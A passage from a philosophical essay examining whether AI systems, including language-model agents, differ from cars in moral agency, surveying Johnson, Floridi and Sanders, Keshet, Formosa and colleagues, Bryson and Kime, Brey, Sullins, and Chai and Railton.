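Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, raises a more basic objection to the appeal to freedom, pointing out that Johnson assumes a libertarian view of free will. On this view, people are free, and they could not be if earlier causes determined everything they did. Compatibilists think that people act freely when they act on their own reasons in the right way, whether or not earlier causes determined those reasons. A compatibilist would look for some further difference between John and Jack, such as a horror of violence that only Jack feels. Without any difference, John's shooting would seem to be a matter of chance, which is an odd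 basis for blaming him.

Johnson's best reply is to drop the requirement of undetermined freedom and keep the rest of the first condition. Compatibilists also require an agent to have reasons and act on them, and a computer with no mental states has no reasons. The argument would then depend on what particular machines are like rather than on an unsettled question about free will, so it could be right about the computers of 2006 and wrong about later ones.

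### The landmine and the program that learns

Johnson tests her view on a landmine that soldiers lay during a battle. Many years later, a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. Nobody helps the mine explode, and nobody could have predicted when it would. Johnson grants that there are good reasons to say the mine behaves autonomously, but she thinks saying so is a mistake, because people built that independence into it. The designers and soldiers did not mean to kill that child, but their intentions still explain why the mine was in the field and why it went off under a child's weight, whereas no one's intentions explain why a rock falls.

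In Johnson's account, an act done with an artefact involves a designer, the artefact and a user. Each has intentionality, though the artefact's is not a state of mind. An artefact is "poised" to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, as a search engine turns typed words into a page of results. The designer makes it that way, and the user sets it going. A landmine is poised very crudely, since enough pressure from any source produces the same explosion. The user could not act without the artefact, and the artefact would not exist without the designer. Johnson concludes that all three act together and that moral evaluation should cover all three.

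Johnson then imagines a far more sophisticated artefact, a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm (harmful software) in each one it finds, and reports back to its user. It also learns from its attempts which technique works best on which kind of machine, so that in time neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson argues that the added complexity, the learning and the wider range of inputs and outputs do not change the relationship between the artefact and the people behind it. "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," she writes. In her view, the designer's and user's ignorance means only that they are engaging in "risky behavior" and should take more care.

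The point about risk is persuasive for this program. Anyone who releases it knows that it will break into computers and that its methods will change, so not knowing the details is a poor excuse. The point is less persuasive for a designer who tests a system thoroughly and has no warning of what it later does, because Johnson himself holds that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee.

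Her remark about learning may also rule out human agents, if it means that nobody can be an agent whose way of learning was shaped by something else. People do not choose their genes or their parents, and they learn with brains that evolution and upbringing have shaped.

Johnson could reply that evolution has no purposes, whereas a programmer does. Many philosophers think this difference matters for humans. Derk Pereboom, who doubts that we have the free will that blame requires, imagines neuroscientists who program a man early in life to reason selfishly. As an adult, he reasons his way to a murder. Most people hesitate to blame him. Pereboom thinks we should be just as hesitant to blame anyone whose character has causes outside their control. But some compatibilists answer that manipulation by another agent is a special case. On their view, a program deliberately shaped by its designers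 is more like the manipulated man than like an ordinary adult.

But other people's purposes shape an ordinary upbringing too. An army trains recruits to shoot on command, and if a soldier shoots a prisoner, we may blame both the soldier and the officers who did the training. So the fact that someone designed a learner's education is a reason to hold the designer responsible, but it is not enough to excuse the learner.

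A more modest reading of Johnson's remark avoids the difficulty. The worm-planting program had no reasons of its own before it learned anything, and getting better at breaking into computers did not give it any. A child becomes responsible by learning to recognise and weigh reasons, which is more than becoming skilled. On this reading, the example shows that learning as such is not enough to make a program responsible, but leaves open whether a different kind of learning might be.

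### Three meanings of "agent"

In *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency*, a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Johnson and Noorman (2014) give the example of Johnson's refrigerator. It keeps itself at the right temperature, and one could call it an autonomous agent acting on her behalf. But it works only if she plugs it in and pays the electricity bill, and if the power company's employees turn up for work. The word "refrigerator" refers to a box of metal and plastic, not to any of these people. Similarly, most aircraft autopilots take control when a pilot flips a switch. Engineers could build one that takes over by itself, but that would be the engineers' decision.

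When people call artefacts agents, Johnson and Noorman find, they may mean any of three things:

- **Causing effects.** An artefact is an agent if it makes a difference to what happens, as a thermostat or a gun does. It does so only in combination with people.
- **Acting for someone.** An artefact is an agent if it performs a task on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. A traffic light does the work of an officer directing traffic.
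- **Acting autonomously.** An agent is something that can think, decide and intend, and then act accordingly.

They accept talk of artefacts as moral agents in the first two meanings. They find the third troubling because writers tend to start from some likeness between machines and people and then credit the machine with the moral status that goes with human autonomy. According to Tollon, they resist this because rules about how one ought to behave make sense only for a being that can choose freely how to act. A machine can take over a person's task without taking over the person's moral position. For example, a faulty traffic light that causes a collision does not deserve blame as a careless traffic officer would.

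Here is how the three meanings apply to the four comparison cases, with autonomy split into its engineering and moral senses:

| Case | Causes effects | Acts for someone | Autonomous in the engineering sense | Autonomous in the moral sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Yes | Only in functions such as its safety alarms | No | No |
| Car with driver assistance | Yes | Yes, for example by braking for the driver | Partly | No |
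| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, on Johnson and Noorman's view |

The machines further down the table are more independent and take on more of people's work, but the last column stays the same. This is the core of the case for calling an autonomous AI a tool. An opponent has to dispute the last column, since it is the only one that bears on responsibility.

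Johnson and Noorman warn that confusing the two senses of autonomy can have moral consequences. Tollon shows how easily the two are confused, using the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark about military robots that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon imagines a drone that flies to a location a person has programmed into it and strikes without further human control. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but the error was human and nobody would blame the drone. If Sparrow meant moral autonomy, his remark is nearly true by definition, and it remains open whether any drone has that kind of autonomy.

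Tollon would stop describing the design of AI systems as "autonomous" even in the engineering sense. Tollon draws on the computer scientist Richard Alterman, who questioned the usual division between a "getting ready" stage, when people prepare a system, and a "running" stage, when it operates alone. If an error occurs in a running system, engineers take the system back, fix it and release it again, so its intelligence is the joint product of people and machine over many such cycles.

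That is a good point about who deserves credit for the system, but the engineering term is still useful. A driverless taxi that was in the workshop yesterday still drives today with nobody at the wheel. "Autonomous" can accurately describe who controls the taxi on the road without implying that the taxi made itself.

### Random sampling and choice

Johnson's argument was about computers in general. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet makes an argument about language models that doesn't assume undetermined freedom.

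The argument begins with the idea that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. We blame a person who deliberately deceives someone, because the deception expresses a commitment, however bad, but we don't blame a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Keshet thinks commitment has two requirements.

For Keshet, responsibility needs free will, which is made up of two abilities. The first is intrinsic intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something for the thinker, regardless of how anyone else interprets them. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The second is the ability to treat an action as one's own, as people do when they recognise that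 they have broken a promise. Language models have neither ability, so they are not responsible for what they produce.

The paper's title refers to the way these models generate text. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j) / T)

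Here p(i) is the probability of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The program then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a language-model agent has drafted an email and the only possible next tokens are "send", with a score of 2, and "wait", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "send" is about 73 per cent. At 0.5 it rises to about 88 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

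At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs on the same draft would produce about 73 sent emails and 27 delays. Like John and Jack, two runs can start from the same place and end differently. Keshet replies to anyone who sees freedom in this variation that randomness makes an outcome harder to predict without making it anyone's own. The random draw involves no weighing of sending against waiting and no endorsement of either.

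This is right, and it creates a problem for Johnson. If a difference that reasons do not explain is mere chance in a language model, she needs to say why it is a free choice in John. Compatibilists do not have this problem, because they do not think freedom consists in such differences.

But Keshet's point about sampling doesn't settle whether language models deliberate. Any deliberation would presumably take place while the model computes the scores, before it samples a token. A developer can remove the randomness by setting the model to always take the top-scoring token, and the question of whether it deliberates would remain. Keshet also holds that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers, pick answers by likelihood, consistency or some external score and do not recognise reasons as reasons. That conclusion depends on the claim about intrinsic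 intentionality, for which Keshet draws on Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

Keshet also supports the claim with a partly outdated description of training. According to the paper, developers train models to predict the next token in human text, sampling plays no part in training, and the objective captures statistical regularities in language but not truth. This fits the first stage of training. Developers of current models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers by sampling, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Where the score depends on whether a calculation is correct or software works, the training does track truth.

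Keshet can answer that the developers still decide what to reward, so any goals the model acquires come from them. That may be true, but this repeats the argument from upbringing, and the soldier's training also came from other people.

Functionalists object more broadly that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, so a machine with the right organisation would have real beliefs. Keshet replies that behaving like a thinker does not establish that the machine's states mean anything to it. This is correct, but the argument needs the stronger claim that they mean nothing to it. Describing the mechanism is not enough to establish that, since a description of a brain's firing neurons would not mention beliefs either.

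The paper's most persuasive evidence is an example about promises. According to the paper, a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. "No capacity" is too strong for today's models, which can acknowledge and repair a contradiction if a user points it out in the same conversation. But nothing carries over between conversations unless the developer has provided stored memory, and a stored note about a promise is not in itself a commitment to keep it. People also contradict themselves, but others can later hold them to what they said.

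### Goals and values from outside

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, require much less for agency than Keshet does, but still conclude that current AI lacks it. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, swimming towards nutrients and away from harmful substances. It needs no consciousness to do this. They argue that machine-learning systems, in contrast, operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", and that their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". They also describe systems like ChatGPT as reactive and unable to learn from experience in real time.

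This description does not fit the language-model agents of 2026 very well. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a website is slow and fix it. No programmer wrote that goal into the agent, so its objective isn't "pre-programmed". The agent breaks the task into steps, runs tests, reads the error messages, drops an approach that fails and tries another. Its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn as it did in training, but it does adapt to what it finds.

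Formosa and colleagues could restate their point as being that the agent's goals come from outside, since the user sets the task and the developers shaped the tendency to carry out tasks. But the bacterium did not choose its goal either, since evolution gave it the tendency to stay alive. A better distinction is that the bacterium has something at stake. It dies if it fails to find food, whereas nothing similar happens to the agent if the website stays slow. This difference has little to do with responsibility, though, since no one would blame a bacterium.

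Their account of autonomous agency is more relevant. On their spectrum, the engineering autonomy of a self-driving car is a long way below the autonomy of a mature human. Full autonomy has three main requirements:

- **Setting one's own goals.** An autonomous agent can create, change and rank its goals. On one influential view, it must also be able to want to have the desires that it acts on.
- **Genuine choice.** An autonomous agent needs a range of worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a man trapped in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but not one that lets him direct his life.
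- **Critical reflection.** An autonomous agent can examine its own values and revise them.

Formosa and colleagues add that autonomous people need attitudes such as self-respect. A language model can produce "I respect myself", but they deny that it has the self-understanding needed to make the sentence true.

A language-model agent only partly meets the first requirement, because it sets and ranks many smaller goals to serve one that somebody gave it. It often has a wide range of options, so the second requirement is a weaker objection to it than to the man in the pit, unless an option counts only if the agent cares about it. The third requirement is the hardest to meet. When a user asks, a model can criticise its instructions and even the values its developers trained into it. But in ordinary use this criticism doesn't change those values, which developers change by retraining the model.

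The paper compares current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison is revealing, but it fits poorly with the idea that AI is like a car. Oppression damages autonomy in someone who could otherwise have had it. We may blame such a person less, but we still treat them as a moral agent. The same comparison would make no sense for a car. Formosa and colleagues should either drop it or admit that a language model is closer to having values than a car is.

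They allow that a future system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it acted as an explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, across a wide variety of new situations. One promising method, which they take from Wallach and Allen, combines learning from examples with explicit ethical principles. They are unsure whether this would be real deliberation or sophisticated pattern matching. Their verdict on AI is therefore much more provisional than Johnson's.

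### A difference of degree

In *Just an Artifact* (2011), Bryson and Kime argue that the dangers of AI and our obligations to it are "not qualitatively different" from those of factories, advertising, weapons or political systems. Computers can magnify people's mistakes, but so can levers, pulleys and organised government. Cars are one of their examples. Road accidents kill many people every year, and a ban on cars would end this, yet societies keep them because people value the convenience. We already make hard decisions about the worth of an artefact compared with human lives, without regarding the artefact as a culprit.

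Bryson and Kime also explain why AI seems different from other tools. Other animals used to be the things most like us, so people came to define humanity by what animals lack, especially language, mathematics and reason. When a machine displays one of these, we identify with it and expect it to share the rest of our psychology, including our desire for power. Their counterexample is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion but had no representation of power or human society, except perhaps in the values it gave to chess pieces. A computer worm can disable machines all over the world, but it no more intends to do so than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

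Deep Blue is no longer a typical AI system. A language model can write at length about power and society, so its defenders cannot dismiss the question of whether it wants power by pointing out that the program contains nothing on the subject. Bryson and Kime also argue that humans want power, love and company because of how they happened to evolve, and that intelligence need not come with any of these desires. This argument applies better to language models, which could describe ambition without having it.

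An opponent can accept that AI differs from a lever only in degree and still deny that the two have the same moral status. A newborn baby becomes an adult through a series of small changes, yet only the adult is responsible. Responsibility depends on which quality is increasing, and the baby gradually comes to understand its conduct and answer for it. From levers to cars to trading software, machines gained power, speed and range, and no amount of these adds up to responsibility. Bryson and Kime are right about that history, but it does not show whether language models have also begun to gain some of the child's understanding or ability to answer for its conduct.

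Bryson and Kime gave the example of credit card companies, which used programs to flag unusual spending and then had a member of staff phone the customer to check. The program might block a card, but nobody was arrested solely because the program had flagged them. Bryson and Kime considered this a responsible way to bring AI into society. Many language-model agents now act without such a check. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that autonomous systems can act faster than human overseers can intervene. On Bryson and Kime's view, removing the check would increase the responsibility of the people who removed it, because doing so was their decision.

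### How calling AI an agent affects responsibility

Johnson has a practical reason for her position as well as a theoretical one. She thinks crediting computers with independent moral agency is dangerous because it separates what they do from the people who build and deploy them. It encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic, beyond human control, which makes them less likely to intervene and leads to worse designs. The article on AIhub makes a current version of the same complaint, that calling functional independence "moral agency" gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

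Lawyers have a reason to want some way of talking about AI agency, because many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that the law treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and they apply this to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. A court could find that a chatbot acted "intentionally" in a defined legal sense and then make the company pay. They argue that this approach preserves human responsibility and doesn't require granting AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral standing. If they are right, the danger Johnson describes comes only from careless talk of agency.

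Brey suggests a middle category that Johnson's argument lacks. He thinks that some software may become able to deliberate about moral questions, and that people already expect technology not to produce unethical results. Such software would have two of the three features of a standard moral agent. Brey would call it a "quasi-moral agent" because it would still lack the third, responsibility, which he ties to free will and the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In 2014 he thought that the vast majority of intelligent software did not qualify and was only a moral factor, like a speed bump. A language-model agent is a much stronger candidate than that software, and an ordinary car is not a candidate at all.

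## The argument that autonomy and learning set AI apart from cars

Johnson regarded a program's ability to learn as one more thing its designers had built into it. Two years earlier, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) had made learning a requirement for being an agent at all. In their view, which they called "mind-less morality", a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, as long as it interacts with its surroundings, can change by itself and can change the rules it works by.

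An ordinary car fails Floridi and Sanders's test and some software passes it, so their account gives a precise argument to anyone who thinks comparing AI to a car underrates AI. But the argument concerns only agency. Floridi and Sanders accept the main premise of the weak-agency claim, that machines do not deserve blame, and dispute only that cars and AI belong in the same class.

### What an observer takes into account

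Floridi and Sanders hold that a thing is an agent only relative to a "level of abstraction". In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) explains the idea with a conversation about an object that is probably a car. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and its single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, notices that the engine is not the original one. Carole, an economist, talks about its market value and the price of spare parts. All three describe the same object correctly but attend to different features of it.

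Floridi calls a feature with a defined range of possible values an "observable". A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A buyer who cares about everything Anne and Ben mention uses a more concrete level than either of them.

The choice of level of abstraction can make a machine look more independent than it is. Someone who observes a car's speed, but not the position of its accelerator pedal, sees the car reach 60 miles per hour for no visible reason. Someone who also observes the pedal can see that the car is responding to the driver. Floridi argues that this doesn't make agency a matter of taste, because people choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose.

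### The three criteria

Floridi describes a machine as a system that has states and moves from one to another by rules. In symbols:

s(t+1) = R(s(t), x(t))

Here s(t) is the system's state at time t, x(t) is any input from outside, and R is the rule that determines the next state. At a given level of abstraction, an agent must meet three criteria:

1. It is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other.
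2. It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without directly responding to an input.
3. It is adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rule R.

This kind of autonomy is even less demanding than the engineering kind, since a pendulum has it. Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the three criteria, a postbox is only interactive, and a human being meets all three. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, whereas the solar system is autonomous and adaptable but not interactive.

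Floridi's criteria are meant to keep things like storms from counting as agents. He points out that if an agent were anything that affects its surroundings, the definition would not distinguish a person from an earthquake.

Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and defines a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. He imagines two agents, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both record how a patient is doing, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures based on past successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is a machine, and Floridi argues that an observer who cannot tell which is which should call both moral agents.

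### Applying the criteria to the four cases

Suppose the observables include everything a user could notice over several months, including the controls and the user's own instructions, but not the software. The four comparison cases then come out roughly as follows:

| Case | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Yes | Hardly | No, unless wear counts | No |
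| Car with driver assistance | Yes | Partly | Usually not | Probably not |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Mainly through software updates | Doubtful |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a task or through stored notes | Yes |

An ordinary car is not a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition, although it can kill people. Their definition is stricter than weak moral agency only because it requires more of an agent. As with weak moral agency, an agent counts as a moral one if it can cause good or harm.

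The hardest case to classify is the self-driving taxi in Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back*, which learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. Figà-Talamanca considers this enough to satisfy all three criteria, including adaptability. But a car that always picks the quickest open road follows the same rule before and after it learns of the obstacle, even though its route changes. To be adaptable, it would have to change the rule itself, for example by approaching a particular junction more slowly after several near misses there.

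A taxi company's engineers can make that kind of change by retraining the software and sending an update to the whole fleet. Whether the taxi adapted or the company adapted it depends on whether the observer counts the engineers as part of the system.

### How a machine can lose its adaptability

Floridi's main example of learning is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 and that learns noughts and crosses without any electronics. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box holds beads of different colours, and each colour stands for a legal move. To make a move, an operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead of the colour played from each box used. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads of the colours played.

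Suppose a box contains two red beads and two blue ones, so the chance of the red move is 1/2. If Menace plays red and loses, one red bead is removed and the chance falls to 1/3. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent but can't see it learn. Over a whole tournament its play clearly improves, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions sees a procedure that never changes. The bead counts are then part of the machine's state, and one fixed rule, F, updates everything:

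(s(t+1), R(t+1)) = F(s(t), R(t), x(t))

At this level Menace is not adaptable, and so it is no longer an agent.

The same can be true of a language-model agent. A user sees it abandon an approach that failed an hour ago. An engineer who counts the stored record of the task as part of the agent's state sees an unchanged network processing a longer text. By Floridi's criteria, the system is an agent as the user describes it but not as the engineer does.

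Floridi thinks the level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for most commercial software, because buyers can't read the code. Oddly, this implies that if a company published everything about a closed system, the system could stop being an agent for anyone who studied it, though it would behave exactly as before.

He defends his view by arguing that neuroscience might one day explain people in the same way, and a test that excluded machines on these grounds would then exclude everyone. This is fair, but it also counts against his own account. If a person would still be an agent after their brain had been completely explained, then being an agent does not depend on how much an observer can see.

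Menace also shows that the criteria have little to do with intelligence. It is a collection of matchboxes, yet it meets them at the tournament level, while a strong chess program with fixed rules would fail. The criteria therefore don't support people who reject the comparison with cars because AI is much more intelligent.

### A moral threshold for a taxi

Floridi and Sanders also define an agent as morally good if a number calculated from the values of its observables stays within a set limit, and morally evil if it doesn't. A threshold function calculates the number, and people choose the limit, called the tolerance. Floridi's examples include an email filter, where the number is the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly, and a hospital thermostat, where it is the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

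For a driverless taxi, the number could be the rate at which it passes dangerously close to pedestrians:

f = 10,000 × n / d

Here n is the number of close passes and d is the distance driven in kilometres. The figures below are invented. In the last row, n also counts each ambulance the taxi has blocked, with the same weight as a close pass.

| | Taxi A | Taxi B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (km) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
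| Close passes | 1 | 3 |
| Ambulances blocked | 4 | 0 |
| f, counting close passes only | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| f, counting both | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The same driving can count as good or evil, depending on the function and the tolerance. If the function counts only close passes and the tolerance is 0.5, taxi A is good and taxi B is evil. Raising the tolerance to 1 makes both taxis good. If the tolerance stays at 1 and the function also counts ambulances, taxi A is evil and taxi B is good.

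Floridi acknowledges that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. They also choose what to measure and how to weigh it, so people, rather than the taxi, do nearly all the moral thinking. A regulator could set a threshold for an ordinary car's braking distance in the same way. "Morally good" here means little more than "meets a safety standard", which is not evidence that the taxi is a moral agent.

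### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi accepts that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software, and notes that nobody scolds their iPhone apps. He therefore separates two ideas that people usually conflate, and holds that machines can be morally *accountable* but are not morally *responsible*. An agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is the source of it. To be responsible as well, the agent must have had the right intentional states.

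Floridi's use of "accountable" is nearly the reverse of the ordinary one, in which an accountable person has to answer for what happened. He means something closer to causal responsibility, restricted to things that pass his test for agency.

Floridi gives three examples of moral agents that are not responsible. Parents correct small children long before the children can be held responsible for anything. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, though for them the search is a game. Oedipus, in Greek legend, killed his father and married his mother despite doing his best to avoid both. He concludes that it is a "juridical fallacy" to reduce all moral guidance to questions of responsibility.

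Oedipus is a poor example because he was an ordinary adult who had an excuse for two acts but was responsible for much else he did. Children and dogs are better evidence that we can sensibly guide and correct a creature without blaming it. But parents also correct children to help them eventually become responsible, and nobody corrects an email filter for that reason.

In practice, accountability would mean dealing directly with a harmful machine. Floridi suggests three measures that parallel how societies treat offenders: modifying the machine, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. He compares them to what antivirus software already does with infected files. These measures would prevent harm without punishing the machine.

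He thinks this would end the search for a guilty individual in cases where there may not be one. Teams write software, managers shape it, and its outside components may have uncertain origins. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues describe such a case. A machine-learning system that Amazon developed to rate job applicants marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon eventually shut it down. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm, from the system itself to the managers who adopt it and the people who supply its training data, often unknowingly.

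Amazon didn't need a theory of machine agency to trace the unfair ratings to the system, just as a mechanic doesn't need one to trace a crash to the brakes. Floridi's kind of accountability does not help to answer the difficult question of which of the people involved should have prevented the harm.

### Leaving out the makers and users

Johnson objects that a level of abstraction that leaves out the makers and users is the wrong one. If designer, artefact and user always act together, as she argued, then Floridi and Sanders have made the machine look independent by leaving out the people it depends on. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues that they also neglected the related question of whether a machine could change its own programming so much that its designer would no longer be responsible for its behaviour.

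Floridi insists that calling a machine a moral agent does not relieve its creator of responsibility. He compares engineers to the parents of a man in his thirties who turns out to be a serial killer. People may blame the parents bitterly, but the parents will not go to prison.

This comparison counts against his argument. The parents can stay out of prison partly because their son, a responsible adult, goes instead. If a machine takes the son's place, nobody answers for the killings in that way. So the less responsible the machine is, the more reason there is to consider whether its makers are responsible.

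Still, Johnson's level does not suit every purpose. An engineer deciding which of a hundred programs to disconnect needs to know which one is causing the damage, and can find out later who wrote it. A court deciding who should compensate the victims has to consider the makers.

Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus to make a similar objection. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches an object, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that an arm meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria but is not an agent, because its behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. On this view, AI systems likewise make sense only in relation to the people who use them or the wider social and technical system they operate in. Figà-Talamanca would call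 them "scaffolds", meaning parts of the surroundings that agents adapt for their own purposes.

The example of the octopus's arm shows that the criteria are too broad, but it doesn't show that parts of a larger whole can never be agents. A clerk's stamping of forms also makes sense only as part of an office's work, and the clerk is certainly an agent. But unlike the arm, the clerk has aims outside the office and can refuse to stamp a form. A critic of AI agency would therefore do better to ask whether a system has aims of its own than whether it is part of something larger.

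### Whether the criteria measure unpredictability

Menace seemed to learn only while the observer could not see inside the boxes. This suggests that adaptability depends partly on how little the observer knows about the system. Fritz and colleagues point out that people could in principle inspect every weight in a large neural network, but that there are too many for anyone to fully understand the network's behaviour. Such a network will keep looking adaptable for a long time, simply because it is hard to understand.

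A different difficulty is that brake wear makes a car meet the definition of adaptability. Each use wears the brakes a little, and eventually the car slows less for the same pressure on the pedal, so the car's interactions have changed the rule by which it changes state. Floridi could reply that an adaptable system *learns* from experience and that worn brakes have learned nothing. But then he would have to explain why he lists the solar system as adaptable in his own table. He would probably also have to define learning as change towards a goal, and he deliberately left goals out of the criteria, although he thinks machines could easily satisfy a requirement to have them.

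His reply to the objection that machines lack freedom has a similar weakness. He argues that machines are free enough because they are not deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. A language model that samples its words at random is not deterministic, but the second condition assumes that the model chooses, which is what the objection denies.

The criteria still help to identify machines that need continued supervision. A machine whose rules change after its makers have tested it can do harm that the tests did not reveal, and its owner needs to know that. But a machine can meet the criteria without taking any account of the people it might harm.

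### "Quasi-moral agents" and guide dogs

Brey objects to dropping responsibility from the definition of a moral agent because people identify moral agency so strongly with it. He calls software that can deliberate about right and wrong a "quasi-moral agent", a far narrower category than Floridi and Sanders's. Floridi can count an email filter that learns as a moral agent, whereas Brey counts it only as a moral factor.

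Brey also considers whether a machine could be responsible. Engineers could program it to explain the moral reasoning behind its decisions and to accept users' criticism of them, which would be a kind of accountability in the ordinary sense. Drawing on Bernd Stahl's proposal of "quasi-responsibility" for computers, Brey concludes that even such a machine would not be a full moral agent. Many language-model agents can already explain their decisions and accept criticism.

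Brey's terminology is the better of the two for AI because it reserves the word "moral" for systems that use moral considerations, and the prefix indicates that they lack responsibility.

The philosopher John Sullins, whom Brey names as another defender of moral agency for intelligent machines, proposed three conditions for it in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. People must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm. And its behaviour must show an understanding of its responsibility to another moral agent. A robot nurse might qualify if nobody could explain its conduct without supposing that it "believes" it has a duty to its patients. Sullins does not require the belief to be conscious, or the robot to be a person.

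Sullins compares such robots to guide dogs. People breed and train the dogs for a purpose, yet he thinks a good guide dog deserves some moral praise along with its trainer. The comparison shows that being made for a job does not rule out having some moral standing of one's own.

But a dog also has a life apart from its work, which may be why praising it seems natural. Its conduct alone is a less convincing reason. A guide dog will refuse to lead its owner into traffic, even when told to go forward, but a car with automatic emergency braking also overrides its driver to prevent a collision. The car fails Sullins's conditions because there is a much simpler explanation for its braking than a belief that it has a duty. We can also look for a simpler explanation when a language-model agent declines a harmful request, though one is harder to find.

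### A threshold or a scale

If agency comes in degrees, there may be no definite point at which machines begin to have it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
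- estimating how valuable the results of each option would be
- selecting an option and starting on it
- planning over time and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

Each capacity may vary continuously. Chai and Railton see hardly any agency in a motion-sensitive light switch, which has a fixed response to a stimulus. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent with a low profile, because it can learn a map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. A speck of dust blowing around the room is not an agent, even if it happens to follow the vacuum's path.

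Most of an ordinary car is closer to the light switch than to the vacuum cleaner. A driverless taxi has a much higher agency profile, because it must work out its own steps to a destination and make split-second decisions to avoid accidents. A language-model agent can plan for a wider variety of tasks but may not need the taxi's quick reactions, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. People still supply most of the final goals for both, as Chai and Railton observe of current AI agents generally.

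Floridi and Sanders's three criteria are better understood as a scale on which the observer draws a line by choosing what to observe. A machine can be more or less interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and Floridi himself refers to degrees of these properties when he describes the hospital. The criteria appear to set a threshold because, at a given level, a thing either meets all three or doesn't.

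A cutoff on a continuous scale can be reasonable. Many countries treat people as adults from age eighteen, although nobody matures overnight, because courts need a definite answer and because judgement tends to grow with age. If the cutoff between agents and other machines is meant to assign responsibility, the justification based on judgement has no equivalent, because an email filter that adapts faster will lose fewer messages but is no closer to being able to answer for the ones it loses.

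Chai and Railton's seven capacities have the same limitation, since a burglar's assistant could have all of them to a high degree without caring that the house belonged to someone else. But Chai and Railton add that more sophisticated agents have further capacities, including self-reflection and the ability to regulate their conduct according to norms. A machine that could regulate its conduct in this way would differ from a car in a way that bears directly on responsibility, but a machine could be autonomous and able to learn without having this ability.

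## Whether moral agency needs reasons, understanding or consciousness

Philosophers who think a machine needs more than planning and learning to be a moral agent disagree about what else it needs. Some think it would have to be able to feel. Others think it would have to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and that it could do so without feeling anything. The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate in 2020 and found it stuck between a "standard" conception of moral agency and a "functionalist" one, based on what a thing can do.

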